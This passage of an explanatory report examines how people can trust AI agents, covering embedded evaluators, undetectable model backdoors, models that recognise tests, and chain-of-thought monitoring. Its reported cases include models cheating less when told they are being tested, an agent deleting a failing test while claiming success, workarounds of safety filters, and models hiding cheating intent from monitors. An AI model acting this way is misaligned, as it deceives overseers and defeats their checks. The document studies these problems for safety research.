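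The terms for later work are better. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions, which it says will be narrow. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

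OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Having a reviewer can improve a company's own checks even before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in security tests. The search found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, containing a fourth case. The company then widened its search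 to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Closer access has not meant the public sees more. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

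METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence they cannot see, but they still have to trust METR to accept the estimate.

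### Who vouches for the reviewer?

The hospital can now trust the seller because METR has examined it, but it needs a reason to trust METR. One reason is that, according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. METR has also publicly disagreed with the company, which is good evidence of independence because a captive reviewer would probably have kept quiet. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

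A reviewer with access to a developer's confidential information must be able to protect it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near misses.

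An honest and careful reviewer may still lack a good method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that "auditing" is yet the right word, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that other accountants can apply, but a reviewer of AI risk must rely heavily on personal judgement. Cotra argues that nobody can build safety standards on judgement that others cannot inspect. Nguyen's paediatrician also relied on judgement she could not spell out, but her colleagues could see which babies turned out to be ill. A reviewer who says the risk of catastrophe is low gets very little such feedback.

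The programmer Ken Thompson described a similar regress in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson showed how to hide a back door so that no one could find it by reading source code:

1. He changed a compiler's source so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
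2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated a compiler, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He translated this source once, to get a working compiler that contained both tricks, and then deleted the changes from the source.

The source code of both the password program and the compiler was now clean. But anyone who rebuilt the compiler from its clean source had to use the existing compiler, which put both tricks back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the code. His example illustrates Ryan's view well, though his remark leaves open how to tell which people deserve trust.

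Reviewers of AI depend on tools and records in much the same way. METR's staff can examine only the transcripts that Anthropic's systems kept and its staff found, and in August the company discovered that it had overlooked some. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, and Bot Mutiny says that METR used most of it to analyse data. If a fault in those models made them overlook evidence against Anthropic, METR's analysis could have missed that evidence too. Nobody has reported such a problem. One section of the *Risk Report* is even more circular, because in it Anthropic's model Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

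In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a partial solution to Thompson's regress that uses a second compiler, written by someone else. The tester uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source, which produces a new working compiler, and then uses that new compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it bit for bit. The second compiler need not be perfect, because the test misses tampering only if the second compiler has been tampered with in a matching way, which is unlikely if the two have separate origins.

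The same idea would support having a second reviewer analyse the same evidence as the first, using another company's models. OpenAI's arrangement partly does this because it has four assessors, but if their agreed scopes do not overlap, none of them will check another's work. Two reviewers' judgements would also never match bit for bit, and both reviewers might use the same mistaken methods.

A second reviewer would need the evidence. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

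## What watching behaviour shows about unwatched behaviour

METR, the hospital and the Commons committee can judge only the evidence they see. All four views accept behaviour as evidence, but they disagree about how much an agent's behaviour, written reasoning and internal states reveal, and about whether people use what they see well and act on it. The view that a test record is enough depends on behaviour revealing a great deal. The view that transparency is necessary depends on reasoning or internal states adding something people can use, which O'Neill and Nguyen give reasons to doubt. The view that only institutions deserve trust depends on those institutions acting on what they find.

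### Many aims fit one record

Every record leaves cases out. Suppose the cloud agent meets twenty kinds of storage volume and either keeps or deletes each kind, and testers have tried fifteen. The five untried kinds leave 2⁵ = 32 possible ways of behaving, all consistent with the record. Testers choose among them by assuming that the agent will treat a new case like the old cases it most resembles. That assumption works for a climbing rope, but testers who relied on it would miss the difference between the two cost-cutting agents.

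Knowing the agent's aims would help predict the other five cases, but the fifteen known cases don't reveal those aims on their own. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) proves that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its acts without assuming something about how rational it is. The paper splits an agent into preferences, which score every outcome, and a planner, which turns the scores into acts. An observer sees only the acts. The proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any tester knows.

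Take a volume that costs $40 a month to store. Two very different agents would delete it:

| Preference | Score for deleting | Score for keeping | Planner | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low bill | 40 | 0 | Picks the highest score | Deletes |
| A high bill | −40 | 0 | Picks the lowest score | Deletes |

The agent that prefers a high bill always makes the worst choice by its own standards. Reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves every act unchanged in every situation, so no experiment can distinguish the two agents. An agent that always defeats itself sounds absurd only because we assume that agents mostly choose what they prefer, and their acts don't establish that assumption.

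Armstrong and Mindermann show that rejecting the self-defeating agent as needlessly complicated doesn't settle the matter either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any correct pair of preferences and planner is enough to generate the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. One such pair combines a preference for doing exactly what the policy specifies with a planner that always does what the agent prefers. Describing this pair takes only a few more lines than describing the policy. That makes it about as short as any explanation can be, but it is useless because it only repeats what the agent does.

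People get round this problem with one another by relying on shared psychology, which is much less help with an AI agent. But the theorem is less of a problem for the hospital than it may seem, because the two agents in the table do the same things in every situation, watched or not. A hospital that knew the whole policy could predict either agent without knowing its aims. Aims matter when the hospital has to guess at cases it hasn't seen, or when the agent's abilities change. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of the billing records after reading an inventory that wrongly lists a second copy. It may want to keep unique records but trust inventories too readily, or it may care only about the bill. The seller then releases a more capable version that checks inventories before acting. If the agent wanted to keep the records, the upgrade fixes the fault. If it cared only about the bill,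 it will go on deleting records and may get better at finding things to delete, which engineers who had blamed the loss on poor skills would not expect.

### A flaw that no test will find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest builder can give a model a hidden flaw that no black-box test will find in a feasible amount of time. In a black-box test, the tester chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. The flawed model gives the same answers as a sound one unless an input carries a secret mark, which the builder can make and the tester can't. A firm that built a bank's loan model this way could later sell applicants the small changes that would get any application approved.

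The proof assumes that secure digital signatures are possible. These are marks that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nobody has proved this assumption, although most cryptographers believe it. If it is true, extra testing doesn't help, because a tester's chance of finding a valid mark by accident is still negligible after three million runs. The 3/*n* rule still holds for inputs like those in the tests, but it doesn't cover marked inputs.

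This theorem is about sabotage and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such a flaw by accident, so a hospital worried about honest mistakes can probably ignore it. But it means that no test record can rule out sabotage by a seller who may be dishonest. The hospital therefore needs another reason to trust whoever built the model, and Ryan would say that trust in the builder was always the question.

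An agent that misbehaved only when nobody was watching would be much easier to expose than one that misbehaved only when given a secret cryptographic key. Testers can't guess the key, but they can try to simulate an unmonitored workplace, such as a hospital. Their success depends on how realistic the simulation is and how well the agent can spot flaws in it.

### Agents that recognise tests

A model that can reason about its circumstances can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as invented-looking customer names in a practice account or files that all date from the same week. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as a by-product of this general ability, which training develops because it helps models pursue goals effectively. If so, developers can't easily remove evaluation awareness while keeping the general ability.

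The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model remarks in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have made such remarks, according to their system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. In an Anthropic study of its Claude Mythos Preview model, cited by Apollo Research, researchers found recognition in 0.8% of cases by reading what the model wrote and in 6.5% by examining its internal states.

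Figures for newer models are higher, but they come from a very different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The shares for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is therefore not evidence of a sevenfold rise from Mythos Preview's 6.5%.

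cheema fairly objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour when it recognised that it was being tested. A model that notices a test might become more careful, or it might conclude that nothing real is at stake and become careless. It might also behave just as it would have anyway, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published guidance. If a model always did so, its test results would be just as useful even if it recognised every test.

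To find out how being watched affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's chain of thought. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, in which the model hides or misrepresents what it is doing, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 therefore behaved worse when it wasn't thinking about tests, but it misbehaved often enough to be noticed in both conditions.

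An easier method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this in November with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. With the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

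The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it still matters for how a buyer should read a public ranking. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The low cheating rate Gray Swan measured for it may reflect honesty, skill at spotting a trap, or both.

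Judging models on tests alone can also make them look less safe than they are. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' conduct in safety tests with their decisions in comparable real work. In each test, an agent working on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use.

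Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told about the tests. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose changed success rates substantially, and giving a false purpose had a substantial effect in the opposite direction. The models with the largest gaps most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a locked folder is a test of persistence may force its way in when the testers wanted to see whether it would stop.

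A model's idea of what the testers want may matter more than whether it knows there is a test. That would fit peralice's result, since the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. It also makes test scores harder to correct. If recognising a test always made models behave better, testers could compensate by lowering every score, but that doesn't work when some models look worse in tests than in use.

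Apollo Research thinks evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any test that relies on behaviour alone. This claim goes further than the evidence, given what Hsu and Arnesen found, and Apollo makes it while asking developers for deeper access to their models. But OpenAI also accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for its study of oversight disagreed about whether honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving, provide meaningful evidence.

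### What a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the value of test results depends on whether the agent recognises the tests. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is bad, meaning it behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. Otherwise the agent is good and always behaves well. The agent passes all 50 tests.

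A good agent was certain to produce this record. A bad agent produces it only by recognising every test. If it recognises each one independently with probability *r*, the chance of this is *r*⁵⁰. The probability that the agent is bad, given the clean record, is therefore:

0.1 × *r*⁵⁰ / (0.1 × *r*⁵⁰ + 0.9)

With *r* = 0.9, *r*⁵⁰ is about 0.005, and the probability falls from 10% to about 0.06%. That is a strong result, considering that the bad agent sees through nine tests in ten. The record loses its value quickly as *r* approaches 1:

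| Chance of recognising each test | Probability that the agent is bad after 50 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06% |
| 0.95 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the agent recognises every test, the hospital learns nothing from the tests about how it behaves unwatched. Every row has the same record of 50 tests and no failures, but the value of that record depends on *r*, which the hospital can't work out from the record alone.

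More tests help only if *r* is below 1. To bring the probability under 1%, the hospital would need 23 clean tests at *r* = 0.9 and 239 at *r* = 0.99, both of which are feasible.

Today's measurements of test recognition are not enough to show that the hospital can trust an agent after 50 clean tests. Those tests would reduce the hospital's suspicion to practically nothing if a bad agent had only a 43% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others. But the 43% counts only transcripts in which the readings tied recognition to a choice, so the model may recognise more tests than that. An average also doesn't show which tests the model recognises. Crude traps may be the easiest to spot, and they often offer the greatest temptation.

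The assumption that the tests are independent is bigger still. Suppose one team wrote all 50 tests and left the same clue in each that it was a test, and there is a 90% chance that a bad agent knows the clue. The agent then recognises either every test or none. The average chance of recognising a test is still 0.9, but a bad agent now has a 90% chance of a clean record instead of about 0.5%. The probability that the agent is bad falls only to 9.1%. Fifty tests from one team may provide little more evidence than one test, and a hospital would do better with a few tests from each of several teams that hadn't seen one another's work.

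The example also assumes a rather reckless agent, which misbehaves whenever it fails to notice a test. A more cautious agent might misbehave only when it had evidence that the situation was real. A test would then have to convince the agent that the situation was real, not just avoid obvious mistakes.

METR (2026) reasoned along similar lines in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. In the example above, which assumed a fixed starting point, a clean record can never make the hospital more suspicious than it was to begin with. In practice, though, a few visible failures are some evidence that the tests can catch failures. If they suddenly vanish, the developer may have fixed the model or the tests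 may have stopped working, and METR had already seen the model reasoning about its test environment. If the developer could explain what it had changed in training and why that should have worked, the first explanation would be more likely.

### What behaviour does establish

Behaviour is very good evidence of what an agent can do. An agent that rebuilds a damaged database in a test can rebuild similar databases, whatever its goal and whether or not it recognised the test. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because an agent may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research notes that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to test in ways that minimise this risk. A hospital testing whether an agent could bypass its access controls can therefore learn more from one success than from many failures.

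Watching behaviour also exposes common faults, especially in real work, where there is no artificial setting for the agent to recognise. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't get to work and then said it had converted them all. Checking a few hundred sessions would probably reveal several such cases, without any theory of what the agents wanted.

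Monitoring more of a model's outputs can reveal rarer faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 3,000 completions would have about a three-in-four chance of missing the fault. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursuing a goal of its own. That judgement concerns the model's aims, so it needs more evidence than the count does. The monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception, which is reassuring to the extent that it would have detected them.

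A system's observed behaviour is a good guide to how it will behave in similar conditions, and developers have begun to build tests around this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures. One method is to simulate deployment before releasing a model, by having it continue real conversations that people had with earlier models.

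*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* found that simulating deployment gives informative estimates of how often a model will misbehave after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation was tested on kinds of misbehaviour whose rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its estimates of evaluation awareness were also much closer than those from traditional tests to the estimates for real traffic. Outsiders can run a version of the method on public collections of conversations, so a hospital's auditor would not need the seller's private logs.

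Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each command changes the files and services that later commands depend on. Another model can make up plausible results for the commands, but unconvincing results would give the agent the sort of clue that the method is meant to remove. The researchers consider realism the main challenge in these simulations, though their results suggest that they can achieve it.

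The method also works only for risks that are common enough to appear in current traffic, as OpenAI acknowledges. Replaying a year of the hospital's records would show how a new agent handles old log files and routine backups, but those records would probably not include a situation in which the agent could have deleted the last copy of the hospital's data.

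## What an AI's written reasoning shows

A simulated deployment also produces the text the agent writes before each action, which can reveal things its actions don't. Suppose both cost-cutting agents keep a file that people still use. One writes that the finance team needs it, and the other that restoring it would cost more than storing it. An engineer who reads the second agent's text learns long before the audit that the agent is considering only the bill.

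Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a readable chain of thought can give people an early view of a model's goals, even if the model never acts badly. The 41 authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend monitoring the text alongside other safety methods, but warn that it may not stay informative. How far the hospital can rely on the text depends on why the model writes it.

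### Text as working memory

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, in which calculation runs only from the first layer to the last. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text, when the model writes a word and the first layer processes it on the next pass.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each can carry out one step of a calculation. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then needs at least ten passes through the model. Whatever its aims, the model can't solve the problem without writing something down between passes, at least nine times in all.

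Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The first claim follows from the transformer's design. The second is an observation about today's models, which learned from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary senses. It could stop being true, since some earlier models drifted away from readable English when developers trained them only on results.

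An AI's written reasoning may be incomplete even when it is readable. An agent might write out a long comparison of storage prices but not say why it was making it, because the reason was simple enough that the agent didn't need to work it out in writing.

An explanation that a model writes after acting is weaker evidence of why it acted than the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The later explanation can't have contributed to the action, and training may have favoured pleasing explanations over true ones. Korbak and colleagues have similar doubts about the step-by-step text that older models wrote on request.

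Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, are more promising. If the developer grades only the final answer, training rewards the written reasoning for helping the model get the answer right, not for sounding good. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that this is why the company made reading the chain of thought its main bet for checking how models behave in new situations. When nobody grades the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad aims out of it.

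Models also write out some reasoning that they could do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity and regard it as less robust than necessity. The hospital may have to depend on it. An agent secretly sabotaging the backups for months would need to plan, and so would probably need to write. But deleting the only copy of the patients' records takes one command, and the agent may not need to write down reasoning as brief as "this volume is expensive." Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially as people hand more high-stakes tasks to AI.

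### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers measure how often a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

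In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks with a planted flaw that let it score well without doing the work. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

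*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a similar test. DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The paper also reports evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, make responses less faithful. This fits O'Neill's argument that people write less candidly for an audience that can penalise them.

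DeepSeek-R1's rates of 39% and 59% come from different sets of hints. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that Chua and Evans tested only hints that invite the model to agree with someone. It also describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The hospital therefore can't apply a rate from exam questions to deletions.

Low rates on these tests are also compatible with the argument from working memory, because taking a hint requires almost no reasoning and a model can do it without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues make the related criticism that such tests don't distinguish what a model must write from what it tends to write.

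Other experiments test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text. *Lie to Me* describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove half its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using the text.

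### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from evidence such as its chain of thought. The text has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it.

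They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement. A model doing long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, but a monitor that also knows the fact can still follow the calculation. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need to see every step behind a deletion, as long as she can tell whether the agent knew it was deleting the only copy.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of misconduct cases it flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of misconduct cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

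Some of OpenAI's tests resemble the hint experiments. The researchers run a model 30 times on an unchanged problem and 30 times with something added to the prompt, then ask whether a monitor can tell from the text when the addition made a difference. They have to allow for chance. If a model answers C in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with one, about a quarter of the hinted runs that ended in C would have ended there anyway. Even a model that reported the hint whenever it made a difference would therefore report it in only about three-quarters of those runs.

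Chance also misled OpenAI's researchers in a test of deliberate underperformance, where monitorability seemed to fall late in one model's training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect and the score reflected noise. They now use 60% of the runs to decide which problems show a real effect and the rest to score the monitor. With this change, the later results no longer qualify for reporting and the apparent decline disappears.

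*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that is easier to run, in which a language model grades the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This would catch an agent whose written reasoning had become gibberish or disappeared. However, an agent could write a clear and complete case for deleting a storage volume and still have deleted it for another reason.

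### Why the text is becoming less informative

For its written reasoning to mislead a monitor, a model would have to control what it writes while it reasons, or do the important reasoning without writing it down. Tests reported in March 2026 found little such control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair a problem with an instruction about the written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often kept failing after noting in the text that they were doing so. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed only 5% of instructions of one kind, such as reasoning about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome".

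Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that the models' poor control over their written reasoning made it more trustworthy, but didn't know why control was poor or whether that would last. The test was also indirect, since it used following an instruction about lowercase letters as a proxy for hiding a bad aim.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

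OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If the flags depend on reading the chain of thought, a model that misbehaves just as often but reveals half as much could produce the same drop. The improvement may well be real, since OpenAI has other evidence, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope. But the fall in monitorability makes the fall in flags harder to interpret.

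OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked for the causes. It tracked how well models control their text and how much they can do without it, and found that different stages of development affect each:

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text | Models that predict text better reason better without writing |
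| Architecture, the model's design | Some changes improve reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks | Can increase control over the text |
| Training on text that other models wrote | Can increase control over the text |

The pretraining result may be the hardest to avoid. Developers measure pretraining progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely options. Lowering perplexity is one of the main ways to make models more capable, so developers would have to give up some of that progress to avoid the effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls for every leading developer to publish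 its own figures.

By the argument about working memory, how much a model needs to write down depends on its architecture. If the 100-layer model could run through its layers ten times before writing a word, it could finish the 1,000-step problem without writing anything. draganover cites a report that Astra uses this kind of looped design.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In March, OpenAI found that one small open model's control over its text fell more than tenfold as the model trained on mathematics. The November study found only that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent.

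UK AISI has measured how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without any written working. Its researchers estimated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about 6 minutes at most.

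Forty minutes of competition mathematics differs from forty minutes of planning sabotage, which would involve reacting to new information as it arrived. But the result raises the difficulty at which a model *has* to write out its reasoning. A person needs only a few seconds to think that a volume is expensive and that nobody will miss it for a year, so the hospital can't count on the model needing to write that thought down.

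UK AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words, so long tasks still offer some protection against such omissions. The models were following explicit instructions, and the study gives no figure for how often similar omissions happen in ordinary use.

In their May report, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. In December, they reported that some of the decline was coming faster than they had expected.

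### When developers train the text

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect of penalising a model for writing that it intends to cheat. With too much of this training, the model stopped revealing its intention but still cheated at a significant rate.

Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 tasks and reveals it in its written reasoning on 38 of them. If training penalizes the cheating it reveals, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, but only the second keeps the reward from cheating. After training, it might cheat on 35 tasks and reveal it on one. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would think the problem almost solved, though cheating had fallen by only an eighth.

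Developers can put pressure on a model's written reasoning without grading it. The same model writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues add that developers may use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

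In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expected that enough grading of this kind would cause a loss. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, found the evidence fairly convincing in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and wrote that it removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

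Publishing a model's written reasoning can create pressure to train it to look good, which gives developers a reason to keep it private. Pachocki writes that this was OpenAI's main reason for hiding the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The second was to stop others from training their own models on it. Korbak and colleagues see a case for showing the text to users, who could then report problems, but warn that developers might train it to look safe to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. They make no recommendation.

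So the hospital may not be allowed to read the text it could learn the most from about its agent. It would have to rely on the seller's monitors or on an outside reviewer with access to the full text. This is still transparency, but for experts, and it works partly because the public can't see the full text.

Some researchers think developers should train a model's written reasoning to be more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicit training improved monitorability, both in models whose text had become less informative and in models whose text had not. Faithfulness improved as well. Much probably depends on what developers reward. If they reward innocent-looking text, the model only has to write innocent-looking text. If they reward text that lets a monitor correctly predict what the model does, a reassuring falsehood should lose the model its reward whenever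 the developer can check the outcome. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

### What admissions and silence are worth

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that a particular deletion was deliberate misconduct. Suppose also that the agent reveals misconduct in its text 25% of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, and that one in a thousand innocent deletions comes with text that looks like an admission.

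An apparent admission is then 250 times as likely after misconduct as after an innocent deletion. Finding one raises the odds of misconduct to 250 to 99, a probability of about 72%. If the text contains no admission, the probability falls only from 1% to about 0.75%, because the agent would admit nothing in three-quarters of misconduct cases.

Admissions are strong evidence of misconduct, even if the agent hides most of what it does wrong, because innocent runs seldom contain them. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to invent a confession. But admissions are not proof, since a model may consider a bad idea and reject it, or repeat an alarming phrase from a document. The engineer should therefore check what the agent did next.

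How much we can learn from a text with no admission depends on how much misconduct the agent would have revealed. If it would have revealed 95%, such a text would reduce the probability of misconduct to about 0.05%. If it would have revealed 2%, the probability would barely change. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't by itself provide strong evidence of safety.

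An innocent-looking explanation may make a monitor less effective. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors are less dependable when little besides the model's reasoning points to a problem. Counts of what models write also need careful interpretation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often Astra reasons in writing about how its work will be graded or monitored. A week after publication, OpenAI revised the section containing this measurement to stress that it covers only what the model puts into words.

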